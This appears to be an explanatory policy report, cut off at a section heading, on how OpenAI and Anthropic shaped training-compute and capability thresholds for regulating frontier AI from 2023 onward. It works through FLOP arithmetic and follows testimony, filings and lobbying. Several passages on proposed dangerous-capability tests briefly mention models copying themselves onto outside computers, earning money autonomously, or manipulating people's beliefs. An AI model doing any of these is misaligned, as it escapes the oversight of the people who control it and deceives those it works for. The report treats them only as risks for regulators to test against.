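# Frontier AI developers' input on compute-based definitions of regulated models in 2023

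## How a rule can single out AI models by training compute

In 2023, governments in Washington and Brussels began deciding which AI models needed new oversight, and the companies building the largest models advised them on which to cover. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Meta all gave input through Senate testimony, policy filings or voluntary commitments to the White House. Several focused on models more powerful than any then on sale. Did the resulting definitions cover only the largest developers' future models?

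If the 2023 definitions left out the models companies already had, there could be two explanations. Those models may have been harmless enough to leave alone, or the companies may have persuaded governments to adopt a rule that exempted their current products. The second would be regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape a rule to serve their own interests over the public's. Telling the two apart takes some arithmetic, because the best-known definition of that year was based on the number of operations used to train a model.

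### Counting operations

Training an AI model is a very long calculation that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. It is usually measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model, such as the 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in the US executive order of October 2023.

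The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is the total number of operations in a training run, however long the run takes. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine runs. ABC News' 2024 explainer, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed no computer comes near. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through an example with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second and so about 1.9×10^20 in a week. By the same arithmetic, ten thousand A100s running at full speed would take about a year to reach 10^26.

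Developers often don't publish their training compute, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the 6 in the formula on its methods page, *Estimation*. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of them, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters.

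Llama 2 70B makes a good test case. Meta released it in July 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. That gives

6 × (7×10^10) × (2×10^12) ≈ 8.4×10^23 FLOP,

about 120 times below 10^26. The same paper allows a check by another route, since it lists 1,720,320 hours of A100 time for this model. At full rated speed those hours come to about 1.9×10^24 operations, so the formula's answer implies that the chips ran at some 43% of their rated speed. Epoch AI puts typical large training runs at 30–50%. The two routes agree nicely.

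The training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model for most of 2023, is much less certain. The most commonly cited figure is Epoch AI's outside estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about 25 times the compute of Llama 2 70B and roughly a fifth of 10^26. Epoch AI based it on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of training. Its list of large models marks the figure "low-precision", while its methods page gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. With an error that large, the true figure could be above 10^26 or below that of Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 probably fell under the American threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI has a measurement that confirms this.

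A rule also has to specify which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest run, because later fine-tuning usually added only around 1% more compute and because developers fine-tune the same model many times. The EU's AI Act suggests also counting fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Fine-tuning added so little in 2023 that the choice barely mattered. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute to run it, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to that compute.

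### Five ways to define a covered model

A covered model is one that falls within a rule's definition. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers should be able to tell before training whether a model will be covered, since a rule about how to build a model is of little use if it applies only after the model is built. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper says that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers.

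A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance and budgets for any run costing tens of millions of dollars. The exact amount of compute is known only when training ends. The developer won't know beforehand whether a model above the threshold is dangerous. As training methods improve, the same number of operations also produces a more capable model, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold.

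A capability threshold singles out models by what they can do in tests, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon. These capabilities are much closer to what regulators worry about, but they can't be tested until a model exists. Before training, they can only be forecast, and Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to do that reliably. A capability threshold is therefore far easier to apply to the decision to release a model than to the decision to start training it.

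Frontier-relative scope covers only models more powerful than the best ones existing at some date. A developer knows beforehand which models those are and can guess from its own plans whether it will surpass them, but it can't make the comparison until its model is finished. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that some of its authors preferred a version that a developer could apply earlier, covering any model trained with more compute than the systems already deployed. That version works only if developers know how much compute their rivals used, and the figure for GPT-4 was not known.

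A definition with a fixed comparison, such as "more powerful than GPT-4", covers no models when it is written, then covers more each year as the rest of the industry catches up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, uses a moving comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes the Forum's definition, which covers models that outperform all those that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under this definition, the number of covered models stays small however capable they become.

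A financial threshold singles out developers by their revenue or spending, either alone or together with a compute threshold. A developer knows its previous year's revenue and its planned budget before training starts, but it learns the final cost only later. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of a state law in the AGORA policy database, combines the two kinds of threshold by placing its heaviest duties on developers that pass 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. However, revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group advising the state's governor, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a fairly small organisation can build a highly influential model, and warns that company-wide measures would cover large firms from other industries that are only trying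 AI out.

The remaining option is to regulate how a model is used, regardless of its size. A company that builds a hiring tool knows from the start that hiring rules will apply, but the developer of a general-purpose model, which customers may use for hiring, medicine or poetry, usually learns of these uses only after release. If the model is open-weight, the developer may never learn of them. The duty therefore falls more naturally on the people who deploy the model. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still think most AI requirements should not be tied to compute, because harms such as discrimination depend on where people use a model.

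Training compute is a crude measure of danger. People thought it usable in 2023 because experiments had found fairly regular "scaling laws": more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to improve performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler connect compute to error, error to capability and capability to risk, but concede that each connection is loose. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, went further in 2024 and saw "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a proxy for risk, ABC News reported. The connection between compute and capability has since weakened further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5.

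### The definition and the duty

A definition determines only which models a rule covers. What the developers of those models must do is a separate choice, so two companies can propose the same compute threshold but want very different obligations. Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Registration requires the developer to tell the government about a model or training run, but not to get permission. A testing duty requires the developer to look for dangerous capabilities, and often to hand over the results.

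If licensing applied only above a threshold set just above GPT-4's training compute, it would exempt universities, start-ups and most open-weight developers, and leave the paperwork to a handful of companies that can afford it. A broader licensing rule could shut newcomers out, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that licences might concentrate power in the companies holding them. In this respect, a large developer that asks for a narrow rule is asking for less protection from competition than it might have, though it is also asking for its existing products to stay exempt.

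When a rule requires developers to register their models, a narrow definition saves small developers very little, because filing a notice takes little effort. It also leaves the government uninformed about models below the compute threshold. Under a rule that requires testing, nobody has to search the uncovered models for dangerous capabilities, even those already in wide use.

Heim and Koessler suggest as a rule of thumb that, all else equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds. The two big compute thresholds of 2023 followed the opposite pattern. The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set its threshold at 10^26 operations and imposed a reporting duty but no licensing requirement. The EU set a threshold ten times lower and, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, attached more extensive requirements to it. The two governments were therefore further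 apart than the numbers alone suggest.

### The events of 2023

- 16 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testify on AI oversight before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- 25 May: Microsoft publishes its proposals for regulating AI, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*.
- 12 June: Comments close at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had asked for views on AI accountability. The companies' filings are the "NTIA comments".
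- 14 June: The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.
- 6 July: Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*, with 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible threshold.
- 18 July: Meta releases Llama 2.
- 21 July: The White House announces voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
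- 25 July: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testifies before the same Senate subcommittee.
- 26 July: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- 8 September: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a framework for an AI law that includes licensing.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 8 December: Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reach a provisional agreement on the AI Act.

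## OpenAI: licences for models more capable than GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his written statement for the hearing of 16 May, the company's chief executive, Altman (2023), asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers of these models would test them before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. Altman did not say where the threshold lay or how to measure it, and he did not suggest using compute.

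### What Altman told the senators

Altman's answers at the hearing were more specific, though not always consistent. In the rush transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared AI to nuclear power plants, asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need a licence. Altman said yes, OpenAI had been calling for this, and he agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away. On its own, that answer seems to mean that GPT-4 should need a licence.

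Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. His third rule would require audits by independent experts, so that neither the company nor the agency alone decided whether a model met the standards. He still hadn't explained which models these rules would apply to.

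Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for something so vast. She had been asking about fake images, including one of Donald Trump's arrest, and Altman suggested requiring people to label generated images. Hirono pointed out that this didn't need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said that licensing was not meant "for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for when developers get closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He didn't know how far off AGI was and thought it might take a long time.

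Senator Jon Ossoff then said that any law would need a section defining what it regulated, and he invited Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman replied that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to pick out the systems needing intense licensing, though he wasn't sure it was the best. He said lawmakers would have to raise or lower the threshold over time as developers found more efficient algorithms. He would prefer a capability threshold, which he called harder to write but more accurate. Lawmakers would list certain abilities, and any model that had them would need a licence.

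When Ossoff asked which abilities, Altman first offered to follow up later. Pressed to "opine", he named the ability to persuade, manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

Altman's persuasion example is hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Senator Josh Hawley that the general ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and the third witness, had cited research, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed users' views. If any model that can influence someone's beliefs needs a licence, GPT-4 may well have needed one in May 2023, and perhaps some much smaller models too. Altman was speaking off the cuff and presumably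 meant a much stronger form of persuasion, but a law would have to specify how strong, which is the hard part of writing a capability threshold.

Senator Peter Welch asked how a new agency might do harm. Altman feared that it could slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, or impose rules that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one couldn't. He said regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, leaving room for start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers. These groups would still have to follow some rules, he said, because even a small model can do great harm. Marcus added the danger of regulatory capture, which a later section covers.

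When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power in AI, Altman said that few companies would be able to train the most advanced models because of the resources required. He saw some benefit in this, because the government would have fewer developers to watch closely. On that view, a narrow definition of regulated models is also practical.

Hawley raised the open letter of that spring in which Marcus and thousands of others had called for a six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4. Altman thought a pause by the calendar was the wrong approach and preferred audits and safety standards that a model must meet before training. He also said that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. (The rush transcript prints this answer under Hawley's name, but it is plainly Altman's.)

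A licence requirement for models more capable than GPT-4 would not have applied to any model OpenAI was selling, or to any it was training unless one of those was more capable than GPT-4. But OpenAI was ahead of its competitors and planned to build a stronger model eventually, so it might well have been the first company to need a licence, and its future business would have been under a regulator that could shut it down.

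### Why leave out the existing models?

OpenAI gave its reasons six days after the hearing in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever about future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would oversee any effort above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold", with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer could deploy them. They also wrote that tracking compute and energy use could help make such an authority workable, presumably because a very large training run is hard to hide.

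Under the heading "What's not in scope", the post proposed exempting companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" from burdensome mechanisms "like licenses or audits". The three founders argued that the risks of the systems of the time were about as serious as those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. They added that applying similar standards to technology far below the threshold would draw attention away from the systems that worried them.

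OpenAI's stated reason for leaving GPT-4 out was that it was not dangerous enough. In his written testimony, Altman cited more than six months of evaluation and improvement before GPT-4's release, during which outside experts looked for problems in areas including disinformation and weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. Altman also reported that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI disallowed, but acknowledged that it could still sometimes produce such content.

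OpenAI's testing went beyond what any law then required, but the company chose the outside testers, set the standard for release and judged that GPT-4 had met it. The refusal rate measures how well OpenAI's safeguards worked on the company's own tests, and is less useful to a regulator for judging what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The senators had no independent way to check the claim that existing models needed no licence. Requiring those models to undergo the independent audits that Altman recommended to Kennedy would have provided one, but the proposed exemption covered audits as well as licences.

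### The June filings

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, is the company's most careful statement that year on which models regulation should cover. OpenAI raised compute itself, rather than in reply to a senator's question. It wrote that its engineering approach required "a unique scale of computing resources" and that this was "a promising basis" for placing extra duties on "actors like us", but it gave no number of operations. It also asked the government to draw the scope of any new regulation carefully, so that all companies could still compete and innovate.

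The duties were registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". A foundation model, in the comment's terms, learns from a large amount of data in order to perform a wide range of tasks, and OpenAI described itself as already building highly capable ones. Within this general limit, the two duties had slightly different scopes:

- **Registration** might apply to training runs that developers expect to produce highly capable foundation models. The government would learn about them early and could prepare.
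- **Licensing** might apply to the creation of models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". Licensees might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security.

OpenAI also suggested licensing computing providers to help with enforcement. Few companies own enough chips for the largest training runs, so the government could find out about many runs by regulating the companies that rent those chips out.

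The licensing formula differs from frontier-relative scope because it compares a new model with models already shown to be safe, which may not be the most capable in existence. OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether a model had met that standard. If regulators accepted OpenAI's own testing of GPT-4, a competitor could build an equally capable model without a licence, and each stronger model that passed would raise the threshold again. If regulators decided that GPT-4 hadn't yet been shown to be safe, the threshold would be lower, and a competitor trying to match GPT-4 could need a licence. The formula also depends on a forecast of the new model's capability. Planned training compute would be an obvious basis for that forecast, but OpenAI didn't connect the two.

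OpenAI's comment was more tentative than what Altman had told Kennedy. OpenAI said future models "may" have dangerous capabilities and believed that any that did should face "commensurate" requirements. Altman would have made independent assessments compulsory, but in the comment OpenAI said they "may be increasingly valuable" and listed open questions about who should carry them out and by what standard. For its current products, it pointed to existing law, sector-specific rules in areas such as medicine and employment, and voluntary commitments. It cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents for licensing, but the comparison is limited because those industries need licences for what they already sell.

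Ten days later, Altman sent written answers to senators' follow-up questions. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) repeated the formula from the NTIA comment almost word for word in his replies to both Kennedy and Senator Dick Durbin. He then listed "precisely how to define such models" as an open question, along with how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily. Five weeks earlier, he had given Ossoff two ways of defining them and said which he preferred. Neither appears in the written replies, which are therefore less specific about the definition than his improvised answer to Ossoff.

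Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman answered by describing OpenAI's own procedure. A safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to have "significantly greater and more novel capabilities" than those OpenAI had already deployed, often because OpenAI had trained them with much more compute. Models technically similar to existing ones did not go to the board, though they might still go through other evaluations. OpenAI thus chose models for extra scrutiny by their likely capabilities, and treated compute as an early sign of those capabilities. Altman did not propose that Congress copy this procedure.

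### The memo and the GPT-4 line

On 20 July, a day before the White House announced its voluntary commitments, Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated* (2023) revealed an internal OpenAI memo listing policy commitments. OpenAI wrote the memo after White House officials met technology executives, including Altman, on 4 May. In it, the company supported government licences for anyone who wants to develop advanced AI systems and seemed willing to disclose more about the data behind its image generators.

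Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told Bloomberg that the company supported licences only for models more powerful than GPT-4, then its best product. The testimony, the May post and the NTIA comment all referred to future models without naming a specific model as the boundary.

Her version is easier to understand than "models previously shown to be safe", but because it fixes the comparison at GPT-4, it would cover more models every year. The formula in the NTIA comment could keep the number small indefinitely, provided regulators keep accepting new models as safe. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said which it wanted in the long run. In 2023 the two would have covered much the same models, which may be why nobody pressed the company on the question.

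The height of the threshold also varied between statements. A law based on Makanju's statement would have covered the next generation of models. Altman's answer to Hirono put licensing at some point in the progress towards AGI, and the May post was about superintelligence, which it placed beyond AGI. A law that applied only to superintelligence could have left several generations of stronger models unlicensed. OpenAI consistently referred to "future models", but its proposals might have been years apart in their effect.

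The protection for small firms was more stable. It depended on what a developer built, and OpenAI did not suggest a financial threshold in the hearing, the May post or the NTIA comment. A start-up that trained a model above the capability threshold would also need a licence. As training methods improve, a capability threshold would protect start-ups less than a compute threshold, because a small company could reach a given capability on a smaller budget.

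OpenAI never settled on whether to measure compute or capability. Altman's written testimony mentioned only capability, his reply to Ossoff mentioned both, the May post put compute in brackets after capability, and the NTIA comment presented compute as promising. The simplest reading is that OpenAI cared about capability throughout, rather than moving steadily towards compute, and suggested compute when it had to propose something a regulator could count. Its employees helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July paper that gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold, but OpenAI gave no figure in its testimony, post or comment.

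### California's bill and the federal objection

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of very large models. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described the bill's targets as "the largest and most powerful AI systems" and said that start-ups working on less powerful models would be exempt. The bill's scope was close to what OpenAI's Sam Altman had recommended to Congress in 2023.

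OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they raise questions of national security and competitiveness. The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI thought that federal agencies had the expertise to handle these, and that states would dilute this expertise by competing for scarce specialists. It also argued that different rules in different states would slow innovation, and that California might lose engineers and companies. In the letter, OpenAI supported the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely and did not dispute which models the bill covered.

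Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That is a little unfair, because the letter did object to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and to a new state board. But it didn't criticise the bill's definition of regulated models.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules would be more convincing if there had been a comparable federal bill. OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it supported, which it described as giving congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widening access to AI research resources and funding AI education. None of these sounds like the licensing Altman had asked for. OpenAI was opposing a binding state law while supporting federal bills that, by its own description, would have required little of it.

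### Second thoughts about testing before release

Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported in March that after Donald Trump returned to the White House, the leading AI companies moved from "begging for regulation" to expressing confidence about growing and beating China. The article followed an interview with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Commerce Committee. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that Altman repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation. He said that requiring developers to vet their systems before releasing them would be "disastrous". Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he answered: "I don't think we need it. It can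 be helpful." He still wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

In 2023, Sam Altman told Senator Kennedy that models should have to pass specific tests before release. OpenAI's later reversal on this requirement is the sharpest in its public position. The reported objection was to any vetting before release, so applying the requirement to fewer models would not have resolved it.

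The company's dispute with the states continued that summer. On 12 August, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In the announcement, it warned that some 1,000 state bills could create a "patchwork" and asked California to harmonise its rules with national standards.

### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), announced on 3 June, proposed a national framework based on what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had in common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarised the plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the contents of these laws into federal law and then override the states.

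The blueprint also gave a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quoted a summary in which CAISI's evaluations would be mandatory for "the most capable frontier models", again a small group. OpenAI had thus moved from proposing licences in 2023 to proposing mandatory evaluations, but according to a news article reposted on longform.social, it stopped short of letting regulators approve or block a release.

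The US government was meanwhile doing something like licensing without a law. In June it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to disable both for all users, and it lifted the controls about two weeks later. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, called this "essentially a licensing regime", with officials apparently making up the rules as they went along. Developers had no published definition they could use to tell in advance whether a model would need permission. Altman was again calling for international governance, now through a US-led regime whose members would share standards and get access to the technology.

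On 15 July, Lehane (2026) asked in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for independent audits, incident reporting, strong security standards and whistleblower protections at "companies developing the most capable systems". He welcomed the California, New York and Illinois laws and called a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan a productive step. But he warned that a patchwork of state laws would divert developers' resources, especially at start-ups and small companies, and that states should not manage major national security risks. The 2024 letter contains the same arguments, but OpenAI now accepted state laws as long as they matched one another.

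By backing the state laws, OpenAI also accepted a compute threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the definitions in those laws largely agreed with those in a federal draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and uses a revenue threshold to help determine which developers it covers. OpenAI had suggested neither threshold in its 2023 filings.

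On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the request included "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Such a requirement is hard to reconcile with Altman's view sixteen months earlier that compulsory vetting would be disastrous, and is closer to what he told Kennedy in 2023. OpenAI also returned to the position Altman gave Ossoff on how to define regulated models, asking for a law based on capability while supporting state laws based on operation counts.

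## Anthropic: capability tests, with 10^26 operations as a stopgap

OpenAI told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that compute was a promising basis for extra duties, but it gave no number. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, twice suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations in its filing to the same consultation, *AI Accountability Policy Comment*. This was more than four months before the same number appeared in the US executive order. In a passage between the two suggestions, Anthropic advised regulators not to rely on compute thresholds.

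The number does not appear in the filing's opening summary or in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the blog post that presented Anthropic's main proposals to the public. In the post, Anthropic said it wanted developers to report "large training runs" without specifying a size.

### Two uses of one number

The 10^26 figure first appears in Anthropic's answer to question 16, on how oversight should follow a model through its life. Anthropic wanted audits during training, directly afterwards and again before release. It also wanted a new round of audits after any major training run that produced a significantly more capable model. There were few good tests for such a jump in capability, so Anthropic suggested treating any run of at least 10^26 operations as grounds for review, as a "rough proxy for the time being". It called model size and compute "imperfect proxies" that could serve as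 stopgaps while researchers developed better tests.

Anthropic also gave an example of a change that an operation count would not capture. If a developer added or removed a classifier, a component that sorts or filters material, the model might score very differently on a capability test and need a new audit, even though nobody had retrained it.

The second use comes under question 20, on record-keeping, where Anthropic proposed that developers register large training runs with their home country's government before starting them. It argued that new capabilities tend to emerge in new and larger models and that some could threaten national security, so regulators should hear about them early. Anthropic said the exact cutoff needed more research, but "a plausible bar for now would be 10^26 FLOP or higher".

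A developer registering a run might have had to supply:

- the model's size and type, such as whether it handled only text
- the total compute and the intended completion date
- a safety plan and risk assessment
- procedures for monitoring the run and halting it
- the team members responsible.

The government would have kept all this information confidential, with legal protection against disclosure and strong security against theft, since a list of the country's most advanced training runs would be very useful to foreign spies.

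Anthropic said the government "could also explore" further measures, including tracking who bought and used the most advanced chips, verifying the safety of large new runs, and monitoring developers remotely or on site. If officials had to verify a run before it could start, registration would become close to licensing. Anthropic left open how to do any of this without harming American competitiveness.

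### The case against compute in the same filing

Question 17 asked how the scope of oversight should depend on risk. Anthropic replied that compute thresholds "change rapidly as the state-of-the-art shifts", and that rules based mainly on compute would probably cover too much or too little. A harmless weather-forecasting model might take much more compute to train than a model that helps people make weapons.

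Anthropic preferred to test for the capabilities that make a model dangerous, regardless of its size. To assess persuasion, testers could measure whether a model significantly changed the beliefs of a varied sample of people on some topic. To assess autonomy, they could check whether the model could upload itself to the internet and earn money. Other tests would cover designing weapons and launching cyberattacks. The persuasion test partly specifies what Altman had left vague in his answer to Senator Ossoff a month earlier.

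With enough research, regulators could then set a "risk threshold" and require developers to evaluate all models against it. A developer could release a model below the threshold after showing that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

These answers are compatible if compute determines which training runs the government hears about and examines, and capability determines which models a developer has to hold back. Registration takes place before training, when there is no model to test, so it can't depend on a capability threshold. This division would also make mistakes less serious, because a harmless model above 10^26 operations would face some paperwork and an audit but not a ban.

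A dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, such as 5×10^25, would not have triggered the compute-based review. Anthropic's risk threshold would catch such models once the capability tests existed, because every model would be tested.

The wait for capability tests could have been long. Anthropic warned that outsiders overestimated the state of AI evaluation and that precise tests for the things policymakers cared about did not exist. Building one test of social bias had taken seven PhD students and a professor six months, or about two and a half person-years. The filing makes sense as a long-term plan, but in the short term Anthropic recommended the kind of threshold it had just criticised, though for fairly light duties.

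Some of Anthropic's other proposals had no compute threshold. It wanted companies deploying AI systems to disclose their evaluation methods and results "in the near-term". It also wanted compulsory red teaming by outsiders, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, before the release of advanced systems, but only once enough good outside testers were available. The disclosure duty could have applied to the Claude models Anthropic was already selling. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, had proposed in May to exempt models below their capability threshold from audits as well as licences.

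### What the number meant for Anthropic's own models

When Anthropic suggested a registration threshold of 10^26 operations in June 2023, no publicly known model had clearly exceeded it. Epoch AI's uncertain estimate for GPT-4 is about a fifth of that, and Llama 2 70B, released in July, used less than a hundredth. Anthropic's next model might not have reached the threshold either. In April, TechCrunch had reported that an Anthropic fundraising document described a planned model, provisionally called "Claude-Next", as needing on the order of 10^25 operations.

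That looks convenient, but the exemption would not have lasted long at the growth rates Amodei gave the Senate in July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, put the increase in the number of chips used to train a model at 2 to 5 times a year. The speed of each chip was doubling every one to two years, which is 1.4 to 2 times a year. For training runs of equal length, this gives

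growth in training compute ≈ (2 to 5) × (1.4 to 2) ≈ 2.8 to 10 times a year.

The 10^26 threshold is about 4.8 times GPT-4's estimated 2.1×10^25 operations. Training compute would grow by that factor in roughly 18 months at the slow rate and 8 months at the fast one. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs would have passed the threshold between late 2023 and autumn 2024. This range is rough because the GPT-4 estimate could be badly wrong, but it suggests that Anthropic was exempting about one generation of models rather than several.

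Self-interest doesn't explain the choice very well either. Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding a confidential notice, which would have taken little effort to file. The compulsory disclosures and outside testing would have been a greater burden, and Anthropic didn't tie those to a number. The stronger objection to 10^26 is that the government would have learned nothing from the registry about the models people were using at the time.

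### Amodei's testimony: which models should face tests?

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than his company had proposed in June. He said that new AI models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the process. Requiring a model to pass a test before release is much like requiring a licence, though Amodei did not use that word.

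Amodei gave the senators no compute figure, and his description of the covered models varied. He first recommended testing for "new and more powerful models", then for "new AI models", and finally said that Congress could go beyond the voluntary White House commitments by "mandating these tests for all models". He presumably meant all models of the kind the commitments covered, but legislators would have to specify that, because "all models" could literally include small student projects.

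For six months, Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people misuse biology. They looked at steps that require specialised expertise and that nobody can learn from Google or textbooks. Current models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them, so he wanted Congress to write policy for the technology of 2025 or 2026.

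Altman had told the same subcommittee in May that licensing was not meant for what models could do at the time. Amodei also expected the serious danger to come later, but he said that existing models were already showing "the first, nascent signs of risk". The public could do little to check this, because he described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Keeping instructions for biological weapons out of a public hearing is reasonable, but it meant that the public case for a future-focused rule rested largely on a developer's own research.

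Amodei put national security first in his list of possible tests, but the tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. He classed these as short-term risks, already present or imminent, so a testing law that covered them would make little sense if it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Amodei's spoken answers also covered models already released. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he tells Senator Blumenthal that the best outcome is "prior restraint", with tests catching dangers before release. But because the science of measurement was still poor, he expected some models to pass the tests and later prove unsafe, and he wanted a way to recall or modify them. He also warned that without good measurement, the whole regulatory apparatus would become "a rubber stamp".

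Amodei accepted in writing that rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that such a slowdown might be necessary.

### Anthropic retreats to disclosure

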